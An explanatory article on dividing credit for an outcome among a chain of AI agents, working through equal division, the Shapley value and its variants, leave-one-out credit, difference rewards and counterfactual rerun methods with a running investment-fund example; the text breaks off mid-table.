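# Assigning credit for an outcome across a chain of AI agents

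## The credit problem in a chain of agents

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a system contributed to a result that the parts produced together. It comes up whenever several AI agents work on one task and only the final result gets a score. An *agent* here is an AI system that receives inputs, acts or writes an output, and passes it on. Most current agents are language models with tools and a role, such as searching or checking. A *chain* is the sequence or network of agents that the work passes through. For example, many agents may search in parallel while others check what they find. Usually one agent, the *synthesiser*, combines the others' outputs into a single answer or decision. In larger systems, an *orchestrator* creates the other agents and routes work to them.

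The *outcome* is the final result that somebody scores, such as a solved task, a trading return or a confirmed finding. It is the result of the whole chain, but the people who run the chain have to act on individual agents. They train some of them further, pay them or their owners, repair whatever caused a failure, and decide which agents to keep. For this they want a number for each agent, called its *credit*. Credit can be negative, because an agent can make the outcome worse.

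Credit assignment usually starts from the *trace*, the stored record of a run. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) treats the trace as a graph of events, including the orchestrator's decisions, the creation of new agents, messages, tool calls and the final combining step. The links in the graph record which events depended on which others. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) defines the task as giving each agent a score that explains its part in producing the final output, given the run's trace, a list of agents and a way to measure the output's value. An investigator can learn from a good trace who wrote what and who could have read it. However, most definitions of contribution refer to runs that never took place, which the trace does not contain.

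### Two scouts and a synthesiser

For example, an investment fund might run three agents. Scouts A and B both search for the same lead, such as a company whose filings suggest that its shares are underpriced. Synthesiser C reads what the scouts send and turns a lead into a decision. With all three agents, the outcome is a profit of 100, in arbitrary units. With C and only one scout, it is 90, because one scout finds nearly everything that two would. Every other combination yields 0, because only C makes decisions and it needs a lead from at least one scout.

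A *coalition* is a subset of the agents, considered as if only they had taken part. Three agents form eight coalitions, counting the empty one:

| Agents taking part | Outcome |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 90 |
| B and C | 90 |
| A, B and C | 100 |

Only the last row describes what happened. The others are *counterfactuals*, statements about what would have happened if one thing had been different. A real fund would have to estimate them, but we'll assume for now that it knows them all.

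Even then, the table does not give a single value for A's contribution. An agent's *marginal contribution* is the change in the outcome when it joins a given coalition. A's is 90 when it joins C (the outcome rises from 0 to 90), 10 when it joins B and C (from 90 to 100), and 0 when it joins only B. Somebody has to choose which coalition to use, or how to average over several.

The simplest rule, equal division, avoids the choice by dividing the outcome by the number of agents, which gives A, B and C 33.3 each. It needs only the total and the number of agents, with no counterfactuals or reruns, and the shares always add up to the outcome. But it ignores everything else in the table. C is indispensable and each scout is nearly redundant, yet all three get the same credit. If the fund adds a fourth agent that does nothing, that agent gets 25 and the credit for A, B and C falls to 25 each.

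The obvious alternatives give different answers. Leave-one-out credit, which is the full outcome minus the outcome with one agent removed, gives each scout 10 and C 100. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the agents could join, gives each scout about 18.3 and C about 63.3. If the fund instead adds the agents in the order they worked (A, B, then C) and credits each with the change in outcome when it joins, the scouts get nothing and C gets the full 100. Someone who sees in the trace that C quoted only A's report might well give B nothing and split the credit between A and C.

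These people disagree about the same run because they are measuring different things. More data would not resolve the disagreement, since the table is already complete. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit methods for language models, defines the effect of an action as the expected outcome with that action minus the expected outcome with a substitute, starting from the same state. On this view, changing the substitute, how the run continues afterwards, or who does the scoring gives a different quantity, and it is a mistake to combine these quantities into one unspecified number called credit.

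### What the number is for

One way to choose between the rules is to ask what somebody will do with the result. The uses pull in different directions.

If the fund owes the supplier of each agent a share of the profit, the shares have to add up to 100. They do under equal division and the Shapley value. Leave-one-out credit gives 10, 10 and 100, so the fund would have to pay out 120.

Deciding which agents to keep requires forecasting the outcome without each one. The forecast loss from removing A is 10, which is the amount to compare with A's running costs. Equal division overstates this loss more than threefold. The forecast loss from removing B is also 10, but only if A stays. A fund that dropped both scouts because their scores were small would lose the whole 100.

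Repair is different again, because it requires finding the agent or message that, if changed, would have prevented the failure. That agent may contribute very little when the chain works well. A checker that passes sound work along unchanged adds almost no content, but if it begins to approve errors it can ruin everything downstream. Jiang and colleagues disturbed agents in workflows with several roles and compared the drop in score with a measure of contribution, computed from the content each agent adds and passes on. The two correlated strongly under moderate to strong disturbances, but in some cases an agent with a limited contribution had a large effect on failure. A ranking by contribution is therefore reasonable only as a starting point in the search for a fault.

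Most of the technical literature on credit assignment is about training. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a number, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that actions that did better than expected become more likely and actions that did worse become less likely. The expected reward, called the baseline, may be the average score of several attempts at the same task or the prediction of a *critic*, a second model that learns to estimate how good the final outcome will be from a given point. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the advantage, which determines how strongly the procedure changes an action's probability and in which direction. Language models often receive a reward only at the end of a task, when a program passes its tests or an answer turns out to be right.

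Credit used for training therefore doesn't need to add up to a particular total. Adding 50 to every reward also raises an average-score baseline by 50, so the advantages don't change. Training does need a number that changes when the agent's own behaviour gets better or worse, and equal division is poor at providing one. Suppose A finds nothing, while B finds the lead. The outcome drops from 100 to 90, and each agent's share drops from 33.3 to 30, even though B and C did nothing wrong. If C fails instead, the outcome is 0 and A loses all of its 33.3, ten times what it loses when it fails itself.

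With three agents and enough repetitions, training can still average this noise away, but longer runs make that harder. In a study of orchestration traces, Zhang argues that when every event in a trace receives an equal share of one final reward, the signal for any single event becomes harder to tell from noise as the trace grows. Zhang's argument is informal, with no estimate of how quickly this happens, but it is consistent with the experience of researchers who saw training become unstable when they applied a standard single-agent method to teams without adapting it.

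### Which step, and which agent

Credit assignment covers two problems that are easily confused. One is assigning credit over time, which means working out which step mattered. For example, scout A may have run twenty searches and found the filing on the twelfth. The other is assigning credit across agents, or deciding how much of the result to attribute to each of A, B and C. The older literature calls these temporal and structural credit assignment.

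Even with a single agent, it is hard to tell which action in a run caused the outcome, and this has become harder as tasks have grown longer. A language model that answers a mathematics question in one go writes between 500 and more than 30,000 tokens (word fragments). According to Zhang's survey of credit methods, a model that works as an agent, calling tools and reading the results, commonly takes between 10 and 100 turns or more, and the total often passes 100,000 tokens. Widely used training methods give every token in the run the same advantage. If the model makes a wrong tool call on its third turn and the task fails, training penalizes dozens of sensible later actions as much as the mistake.

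Solving one problem does not solve the other. The fund might establish that the scouts deserve 18.3 each without knowing which of A's twenty searches to encourage, or it might know which search found the filing without knowing how to divide the profit between A, which ran it, and C, which acted on it. A method for one problem can also distort the answer to the other. Many reinforcement learning methods discount, giving a step less credit the further it lies from the reward. This is often a sensible guess within one agent, but across a chain it favours C over the scouts merely because C works last.

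A chain also has more kinds of things that could receive credit, including steps, agents, messages, tool calls, roles and the orchestrator's decisions. If an orchestrator creates a scout that finds nothing, the fault may lie with the scout, its instructions, or the decision to create it.

### From checkers to teams of language models

The problem has two origins, which were largely unconnected for a long time. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the learning version in 1961 under the name it still has. A program that plays checkers wins or loses once, after a vast number of internal decisions, and Minsky asked how to divide the credit for a win among them. He considered dividing it equally, so that each of a million decisions would get a millionth of the credit. He thought this worked only in special cases, where the elements receiving credit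 were nearly independent of one another, and that machines that relied on it were therefore weak at solving problems.

Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write very simple programs of 64 instructions. Whenever a program worked, the system reinforced each instruction in it. It learned a few trivial tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program can go only to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines, so rewarding instructions one at a time was unlikely to work. Similarly, in the fund's table, A and C are each worth 0 alone, but together they are worth 90.

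The other origin is cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of players can achieve by acting together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value there in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game with several players, and notes its use in economic and political models. Shapley's method takes the value of every coalition, or subset of players, as given and divides the total among the players. Minsky's checkers program has only the final result, which corresponds to the value of the full coalition. The operator of a chain of agents also starts with only the final result, but often wants to divide credit as Shapley does. That requires estimating the values of the smaller coalitions. The operator can rerun the chain without some of its agents, train a model to predict what would have happened,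 or try to infer it from the trace.

Research on learning in groups of agents brought the two lines together from about 2000 onwards, mostly in settings with a fixed number of agents and narrow channels of communication. Teams of language models fit those settings poorly. The agents send each other free text, so removing one changes what the others read and therefore what they write. The orchestrator may also decide during the run how many agents to use, so there is no fixed list of players. Zhang's study of orchestration traces cites Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose developers trained it to direct up to 100 sub-agents through 1,500 steps. Its successor, K2.6, raised those figures to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Research on credit has been slower to address such teams. Only four of the 56 core methods that Zhang's survey of credit methods had collected by the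 end of July 2026 were for several agents.

Runs have kept growing since. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, worked for 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some of the credit is easy to assign, because the team had 60 statements to prove, a grader checked each submission, and the records show which agent submitted each accepted proof. But the agents also shared notes through a common database, and the lead was responsible for dividing up the problem. If a helper's note saved forty others from a dead end, the record of accepted proofs would not show it. Measuring the note's value would require knowing how the run would have gone without it, and a complete table of coalitions for 1,000 agents would have 2 to the power of 1,000 rows, a number with 302 digits.

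## Dividing the outcome by average marginal contribution

The Shapley value averages an agent's marginal contributions over every order in which the agents could join. The fund's three agents can join in six orders, and in each one an agent receives the change in the outcome at the moment it joins:

| Order of joining | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
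| A, C, B | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 18.3 | 18.3 | 63.3 |

Every row adds up to 100 because the agents' contributions take the outcome from 0 to its final value, so the averages also add up to 100, apart from rounding. C gets a large share because in four of the six orders at least one scout is already present when it joins. A gets 90 only when it joins straight after C and before B, which happens in one order.

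For larger teams it is easier to group the orders by coalition. The Shapley value φᵢ of agent i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of agents, v(S) is the outcome that coalition S achieves, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The sum runs over every coalition that leaves out agent i. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For scout A, C alone comes first in one order of six, and B and C both come first in two, so A receives 90/6 + 2 × 10/6 = 18.3. These weights give every coalition size the same total influence. A adds 0 when it joins nobody, 45 on average when it joins one agent, and 10 when it joins two, and the mean of those three numbers is again 18.3.

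### Why four axioms leave only one rule

The best argument for averaging over imaginary orders is that no other rule satisfies four axioms that are each hard to reject. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the full team's outcome. Symmetry requires equal credit for two agents that add the same amount to every coalition. The null-player axiom gives zero credit to an agent that adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity requires that when the outcome is a sum of parts, such as the profits from two trades, an agent's credit for the whole equals the sum of its credits for the parts.

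Each of the simpler rules breaks one of these axioms. Equal division breaks the null-player axiom, since it gave 25 to an idle fourth agent. Leave-one-out credit breaks efficiency because it assigns a total of 120 when there is only 100 to divide. Crediting agents in one fixed order breaks symmetry. In the order A, C, B, the second scout gets 10 and the first gets nothing for equivalent work.

We can see why only one rule remains by splitting the fund's table into pieces that each apply only when every member of a particular group is present. The first piece adds 90 when A and C are both present, and the second adds 90 when B and C are both present. The third subtracts 80 when all three are present, because the second scout mostly duplicates the first. The total when all three are present is therefore 90 + 90 − 80 = 100.

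The axioms require each piece to be divided in full and equally among the members of its group, with nothing for agents outside it. So A and C get 45 each from the first piece, B and C get 45 each from the second, and each of the three loses 26.7 to the correction. By additivity, each agent's credit is the sum of its shares, which is 18.3 for each scout and 63.3 for C. The same steps work for any table of coalitions, with any number of agents.

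Splitting each piece equally among the players it depends on also seems to match ordinary intuition. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) recasts games as problems of sharing the cost of facilities among the players who use them. It reports in a footnote that high school students, fashion designers, actors and others who knew no game theory invariably gave the Shapley value when asked to solve such problems. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the rule is more intuitive than its formula makes it look.

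Additivity is the axiom most open to question. It is natural for profits, which people add up, but harder to justify when the outcome is a passed test or a ratio of return to risk, because adding two such results has no obvious meaning. The axioms also take the table as given and don't account for how agents will behave once they know the rule. The formula is still popular well beyond teams because its axioms are so general, and researchers apply it to voters, model inputs and training examples.

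### Groups, networks and working order

The basic formula treats every agent as a separate player who could join at any point. Game theorists have developed variants for teams with more structure, and in the fund's case they give very different shares.

Guillermo Owen's 1977 variant, the Owen value, is for agents that come in groups. As *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes it, other groups join all at once, while the members of an agent's own group join one at a time. Suppose one supplier owns both scouts, A and B, and will provide both or neither. Only the four orders in which A and B are next to each other remain. The scouts now get 25 each and C gets 50, because the scouts as a group are just as indispensable as C. If the supplier owns A and C instead, C gets 70, A gets 25 and B gets 5, even though the work is the same.

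*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains the Owen value as a two-step division, first between the groups and then within each group. This reduces the computation for large teams. With 100 agents in ten groups of ten, calculating one agent's share takes 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) combinations, compared with 2⁹⁹ for the ordinary Shapley value.

Roger Myerson, also in 1977, considered teams in which some agents can't communicate directly. If the members of a coalition have no connection to one another, his method treats them as separate pieces, adds up what each piece achieves alone, and applies the Shapley formula to the revised table. Nothing changes if each scout writes directly to C. But if A's reports reach C only through B, A and C can earn nothing without B, so A's credit falls to 3.3 while B and C get 48.3 each. Under the Myerson value, the two agents joined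 by a link gain equally from it. Here, cutting the link between A and B would lower each one's credit by 3.3.

The third kind of structure is a fixed working order. Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed in 1992 to average only over the orders that the constraints allow. This restriction is realistic here, since C does work after the scouts, but it gives C nearly all the credit. If C may join only after both scouts, the allowed orders are A, B, C and B, A, C. In both, the outcome stays at 0 until C arrives, so C receives all 100 and the scouts receive nothing. If C may join after just one scout, C still gets 95 and each scout gets 2.5.

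The symmetry axiom must also be dropped, because it compares agents across coalitions that the constraints rule out. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) follows Faigle and Kern in replacing it with "hierarchical strength", which measures how often, in the allowed orders, an agent comes after all the other members of a coalition. All else being equal, an agent with greater strength gets more credit, so the rule favors agents that must work last.

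Constraints can also reduce the indispensable player's share. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) discusses a game in which one player owns a left glove, two others own right gloves, and a pair is worth 1. The ordinary Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove two thirds. If one of the right-glove owners cannot join first, Faigle and Kern's method reduces that share to a half. The paper's own method divides the same game differently again, so there is no single agreed way to extend the Shapley value to constrained teams.

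### Paying for the missing coalitions

A team of n agents has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 128 for seven agents and more than a million for twenty. For a team of language models, finding the value of one coalition usually means running it, which costs money. Results vary between runs, so a reliable value may take several runs.

The standard remedy is to sample random orders, add the agents one by one in each, and average each agent's payments. In the fund's six orders, A's payments have a standard deviation of about 32. With 100 random orders, the estimate of A's credit would have a standard error of 3.2, and reducing that to 1 would take about 1,050 orders. Sampling is pointless for three agents, which have only six possible orders, but the number of samples needed for a given precision depends on how much the payments vary and not directly on the size of the team. With 100 agents and a similar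 spread, 1,050 orders would require roughly 105,000 runs, which is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ but still more than most operators would pay for.

Knowing the workflow can greatly reduce the number of coalitions that have to be run. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stock-trading team of seven agents: three analysts, three agents that turn the analyses into bullish, bearish and neutral outlooks, and a trader. The system periodically computes Shapley values and, if the lowest falls below a threshold, has a language model rewrite that agent's instructions. A coalition can trade only if it has the trader, at least one outlook agent and at least one analyst, which leaves 7 × 7 = 49 of the 128 coalitions. The method assigns the others a value of zero without running them.

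It also reuses outputs. An analyst reads only market data, so its report is the same in every coalition that includes it. If each agent makes one call per run, running all 128 coalitions from scratch takes 448 calls, while running only the 49 viable ones and reusing stored outputs takes 73. This fits the saving of more than 80% that Xia and colleagues report.

Storing outputs works even better when the contributors do not read one another's outputs. In *CASI*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied advertising search at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, where a language model writes five search queries for each request and the system pools the advertisements they find. CASI runs each query once, stores the results, and scores all 31 non-empty combinations of the five with a fixed evaluator, without rerunning the model or the searches.

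Cheng and colleagues prove that for four or more contributors, the values of each contributor alone, the full set, and the full set minus each contributor do not, in general, determine the Shapley value. These coalitions are enough for the fund because it has only three agents, so they make up its entire table. With a fourth agent, the values of the six pairs would be missing, and changing any one of them would change the credits.

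#### Fading agents in

In 1974, Robert Aumann and Shapley developed a method for dividing the outcome of a game among a great many small players without using coalitions. All the players rise together from a baseline to their actual level, and each receives credit for its marginal effect along the way.

In the fund's case, let a, b and c be the agents' levels of participation, from 0 to 1. The formula c × (90a + 90b − 80ab) reproduces the table when every level is 0 or 1. When all three levels equal t, a small increase in a raises the outcome at a rate of 90t − 80t². The average of that rate as t goes from 0 to 1 is 45 − 26.7 = 18.3, which is again the Shapley value. This match depends on the choice of formula, since another could agree with the table but take different values between 0 and 1, and so give different credits.

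*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 1,671,587 active accounts on the social network Bluesky. With a million accounts, it took about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 930 seconds for a Shapley estimate from 1,000 samples. Although the paper is about systems of language models, these accounts belonged to real users. The calculation used three numbers for each account (followers, posts on a topic and replies received) and a formula that turned them into an outcome, such as an index of how heated a topic was. Much of the speed comes from having such a formula; leave-one-out credit on the same data also took only 16 milliseconds.

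The tests with simulations driven by language models were much smaller. With 10 and 20 agents, the rankings agreed well with sampled Shapley values (rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). With 1,000 agents, the rankings couldn't be checked this way because sampling the Shapley values took too much computation. A chain that ends in a trade or a proof has no smooth formula linking its agents to the outcome, so someone would first have to train a model to provide one.

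Tang and colleagues also found that the division of credit depends on which players are included. On one technology topic, the 90% of accounts with the fewest followers received 76.4% of the credit for the heat index. When the researchers drew 100 accounts from the most visible 5%, accounts in the least-followed 90% received only 52%. An operator who computes credit for only the most prominent agents could similarly understate the contribution of less prominent ones.

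### Training and coordinating teams of language models

Several groups now use credit based on the Shapley value, or described that way, to improve teams of language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a training method in which a planner divides a question into subtasks and workers carry them out with a web search tool or a Python interpreter. A single model with 8 billion parameters plays every role. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and each agent's reward combines whether the final answer was right (weight 0.9), the agent's own marginal credit (0.9), and whether its tool calls were valid (0.1). Training then compares each agent's reward with that agent's average over the eight attempts.

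To find a worker's marginal credit, SHARP masks that worker's part of the run and checks whether the final answer is still right. The paper calls this an approximation of the Shapley value, but it is leave-one-out credit, because it uses only one coalition per worker, the full team without that worker. If two workers find the same fact and either would have been enough, both get zero. The planner receives a multiple of the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero.

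SHARP averaged 32.6 across four benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best competing method, which gives every agent the same reward. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, it scored 50.8 compared with 47.0, but the test had only 200 questions, so sampling error alone is about 3.5 points on each score. The share of worker calls that made the answer worse fell from 5.5% to 4.4%, and the share that helped rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. More than 80% of calls had no measured effect. The extra evaluations raised the training time per batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, though the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question, down from 9,100.

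The advertising study is better evidence for the Shapley value itself, because it scored every coalition. Its queries behaved much like the two scouts. In 64% of pairs, the two queries were worth less together than the sum of their separate values, and in only 7% they were worth more. Cheng and colleagues trained models under three credit rules, five times each, and replayed the advertising auction on 1,000 new requests. The model's average value was 60.3 before training. Shapley credit raised it to 66.7, while crediting each query with its value on its own lowered it to 55.0, and giving all five queries the same reward lowered it to 43.3.

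The estimates behind this result were rough. When checked against replays of the auction, the evaluator got the sign of a query's marginal contribution right only 59% of the time. With a different evaluator, Shapley credit was no closer to the replayed credits than the simple solo values were. In a seven-day live test, the trained model increased the company's main measure of value to advertisers by 3.5% over the existing production system, but this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the credit rule.

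*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Shapley value to get agents with competing interests to cooperate. It starts with a game called Escape Room, in which one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1, so that the other can go through a door and gain 10. Neither can gain anything alone and together they gain 9, so the Shapley value gives each 4.5, and the agent at the door should pay the other 5.5. Before acting, the agents consider whether their actions would help or harm others and propose payments. Afterwards they estimate their contributions and negotiate a final division. Agents without any negotiation consistently failed the game. With only the first stage they cooperated, but the shares were often lopsided. With both stages the shares came close to the Shapley value.

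In a second game, four heroes have ten turns to defeat a monster. An attack earns a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attention earns only 0.5, even though the team needs both to win. With the first stage alone, the shares the agents agreed on differed from the researchers' reference shares by up to 6.3 percentage points. With the full method, the largest difference was 2.9 points.

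The agents divided rewards less well in a simulated software company. For a simple calculator app, the chief technology officer received 25% of the reward, but its share under an index based on code, decisions, documents and bug fixes was at most 11.7%. The programmer also received 25%, but its share under the index was at least 30.9%. The index counts output, so it is only a proxy for contribution to the finished app.

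Like SHARP, Shapley-Coop is named after the Shapley value but uses a formula that doesn't compute it. In the calculation that agents perform after a task, every coalition gets the same number, the loss from removing the agent from the full team. The average over coalitions is therefore that same number, which is leave-one-out credit again. In Escape Room, each agent would get 9, and the negotiation would have to reduce the total claimed from 18 to the 9 available.

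*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes deducting the cost of running each agent and then applying the full formula, exactly for small teams and with sampling for larger ones. The results would guide which agents receive later tasks and how much computing they may use. Because of additivity, an agent's running cost comes off its credit. If scout A costs 12 per run, its credit falls from 18.3 to 6.3. But a fund that already has B would save 12 and lose only 10 by dropping A, so a positive net Shapley value doesn't guarantee that an agent is worth keeping.

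All these methods give an agent one number for a whole run, which may contain dozens of messages. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to divide that number among the agent's messages, but reports no experiments. When a run succeeds, the method divides the score among the agents by Shapley value. A judge, which may be another language model, then marks each message as +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it advanced or undermined the agent's overall contribution, and these marks determine how the agent's credit is divided among its messages. If the agent's overall contribution was harmful, the messages that advanced it receive the largest penalties. When a run fails, there is no score to divide, so the method looks for the first error, penalizes harmful steps and rewards attempts to repair the damage. The method depends on the judge,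 and nobody has yet shown that a judge can make these distinctions reliably.

### Coalitions that never occur

The main objection to the Shapley value is that most of the coalitions it averages over never occur. Scout A's credit is 18.3, for example, and 15 of that comes from the order in which A joins C while B is absent. The fund always runs both scouts, so more than four fifths of A's credit depends on a situation that does not arise.

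Some coalitions cannot run, such as a synthesiser with nothing to combine. Others do run, because a language model that lacks an input usually improvises. In one case from *Who Deserves the Reward?*, the worker's search result was masked and the planner answered from memory, giving 85% when the correct figure was 92%. If the planner had remembered the correct figure, the worker would have received no credit for the same search.

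Jiang and colleagues add that a list of members does not fully define a coalition. The same agents can produce different results if they work in a different order or the orchestrator routes their messages differently. The formula needs one value for each coalition, so somebody may have to specify the order and routing first.

Defenders can reply that the hypothetical coalitions provide information that the actual run lacks. The fund cannot learn that its scouts are substitutes by watching them both work, because it has to know what happens when one is missing. This argument is most convincing when the team's membership varies, for example because suppliers come and go or agents often fail. It is weaker for a fixed pipeline, where the smaller teams are considered only to measure contributions.

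There are also practical ways to handle impossible coalitions, and each changes the quantity being calculated. Xia and colleagues keep these coalitions in the average and give them a value of zero. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* leaves them out entirely and shows that, under certain conditions on the remaining coalitions, the Shapley value still has a natural extension. In the fund, where C cannot work without a scout, C gets 63.3 if C alone is counted as zero and 95 if the orders in which it comes first are excluded.

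Yang and colleagues propose staying closer to the actual run by replaying the trace up to a missing agent's first turn, substituting a fixed baseline for that agent, and letting the others continue from there. This avoids some of the stranger coalitions, but the credit depends on the baseline. An agent gets much more credit when the baseline produces no output than when it is an older model that does the same job.

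Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns entirely. Their method follows the content of the final answer back through the trace, identifies which sets of agents were sufficient to support each part, and applies the Shapley formula to those sets. In a medical question-answering team of three agents, it needed 85.7% fewer model calls than running every coalition, which matches what one run instead of seven would save. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with those from the ordinary Shapley value. The two methods provably give the same values when the trace shows every relevant dependency and neither order nor masking matters.

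That condition can fail when agents are redundant. If C quoted only scout A's report, the trace supports giving A and C 50 each. This split doesn't show that B had found the same lead and could have replaced A with a loss of only 10.

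## Crediting each agent with the difference it made

A fund deciding whether to keep scout A only has to compare A's cost with the profit it would lose without A. The argument for counterfactual credit is that every decision rests on this kind of comparison, because anything that would happen under both options can't be a reason to prefer one of them.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for crediting each agent with the difference it made in 1984, using a pair of rescue cases that Chappell (2021) recounts in *Parfit's Ethics*. Suppose you can join four rescuers who will save 100 people with or without you, or go elsewhere and save ten others alone. Equal division credits you with 20 lives for joining and 10 for going elsewhere, but 110 people survive if you go elsewhere and only 100 if you join. Now suppose that three rescuers need your help to save 100 people, and that you could instead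 save 50 others alone. Equal division credits you with 25 lives for joining and 50 for going elsewhere, although joining saves twice as many people. Parfit was criticizing equal division, but the Shapley value gives the same shares if the rescuers are interchangeable, so choosing the option with the larger share would lead to the same mistakes.

### Leave-one-out credit and difference rewards

Leave-one-out credit applies this argument to each agent in turn:

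credit of agent i = v(N) − v(N without i)

where N is the full team. This is the rule that gives the fund's agents 10, 10 and 100, or 120 in total. The calculation needs one run of the full team and one more for each agent, so a team of 100 needs 101 runs, plus repeats to average out noise.

The total credit is too high when agents need one another. If all three of the fund's agents were indispensable, each would get 100, for a total of 300. The total is too low when agents can replace one another. Jiang and colleagues give the extreme case, in which three agents produce the same perfect answer, worth 14. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each gets 0, while the Shapley value gives each 14/3.

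As with the fund's two scouts, each credit is valid only for removing that agent while the others stay, so an operator has to recalculate the credits after every removal. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) shows that an agent's contribution has to depend on which others are present once agents interact.

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer used the same subtraction to train large groups of learning programs. They wanted to give each program its own reward so that the whole group would do well, and they set two requirements for that reward. First, whatever raises a program's own reward must also raise the joint outcome. Second, the reward must depend mainly on what that program does, or the program will have trouble learning from it. Giving every program the joint outcome as its reward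 meets the first requirement but fails the second in large groups. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to stock options, which motivate people better in a small company than in a large one, where employees can hardly see their own effect on the share price.

Their solution, the difference reward, subtracts what the outcome would have been if the agent had taken some fixed action instead:

reward of agent i = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with i's replaced by a fixed one)

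where G is the joint outcome. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any change in i's behaviour moves its reward and the joint outcome by the same amount. In the fund, if B has found the lead and A then finds it too, the profit rises from 90 to 100 and A's difference reward rises from 0 to 10. The subtraction also removes much of the noise. If 100 agents each add an independent amount with a standard deviation of 10, the total has a standard deviation of 100, but each agent's difference reward varies only with its own 10.

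When the fixed action is to do nothing, the difference reward is leave-one-out credit. Wolpert and Tumer called their formula the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. They tested it on a problem in which each player chooses a night to visit a bar, and an evening is spoiled if too few or too many people come. In their earlier work on this problem, the do-nothing version had outperformed a shared reward, sometimes by orders of magnitude. In the new experiments, replacing an agent's action with its average action usually worked better than replacing it with doing nothing.

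That second version approximates what they considered ideal, which was to subtract the average outcome over all the actions the agent might have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. They called the resulting reward the "aristocrat utility". The difficulty is that this average depends on how often the agent currently takes each action. As the agent learns, these frequencies change, and so does the reward it is learning from.

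### Averaging over the agent's other actions

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, found a way around this difficulty. Their method, COMA, which they presented at a conference in 2018, is the origin of most later work on learned counterfactual credit. It also removes two practical obstacles to difference rewards, which need an extra simulation for each agent and a default action that is often hard to choose. COMA trains a critic to predict the outcome for any combination of actions, and then calculates

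credit = Q(actions taken) − Σ π(a′) × Q(actions taken, with this agent's replaced by a′)

where Q is the critic's prediction and π(a′) is the probability that the agent would choose action a′. Suppose that scout A can search in three places, and that the critic predicts these outcomes given what the other agents are doing:

| Where A searches | Probability | Predicted outcome | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
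| company filings | 0.5 | 100 | +11 |
| press releases | 0.3 | 90 | +1 |
| online forums | 0.2 | 60 | −29 |

The probability-weighted average outcome is 89, and each action's credit is its outcome minus that average. Searching press releases gets slightly positive credit because it is slightly better than what A does on average, even if it adds nothing to what B has already found.

The baseline of 89 changes as A learns, but it is the same whichever place A searched on this occasion. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that such a baseline can't bias learning, because its expected effect on the update is zero. It only reduces the noise. This is why Foerster and colleagues could use the aristocrat utility's formula even though the baseline changes during learning.

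"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tested COMA on battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit and seeing only its surroundings. On average, COMA did significantly better than the other methods of its type, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that could see everything. But COMA has to evaluate every action an agent could have taken. That is feasible for a unit with a short list of moves, but not for a language model whose action is a whole message, because there are too many possible messages to list.

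### Rerunning the team from a point in the trace

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace the list with a sample and the critic's prediction with an actual run. They argue that researchers relied on prediction because returning to an earlier moment in a physical environment is difficult or impossible. With a team that communicates in text, an operator can often do this. If the trace contains everything the later agents will read, the operator can restore it up to any message, change that message and let the rest of the team continue.

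Their method, C3, does this in three steps. Suppose scout A is about to send its report. C3 restores the trace up to that point and has A's model write several reports from the same context. It then inserts each report in turn and runs the remaining agents to the end, usually more than once because their output varies, and averages the outcomes. Finally, it compares each report's average with the mean for the other reports. With four reports, the result might be:

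| Report | Mean outcome | Mean of the other three | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 36.7 | +53.3 |
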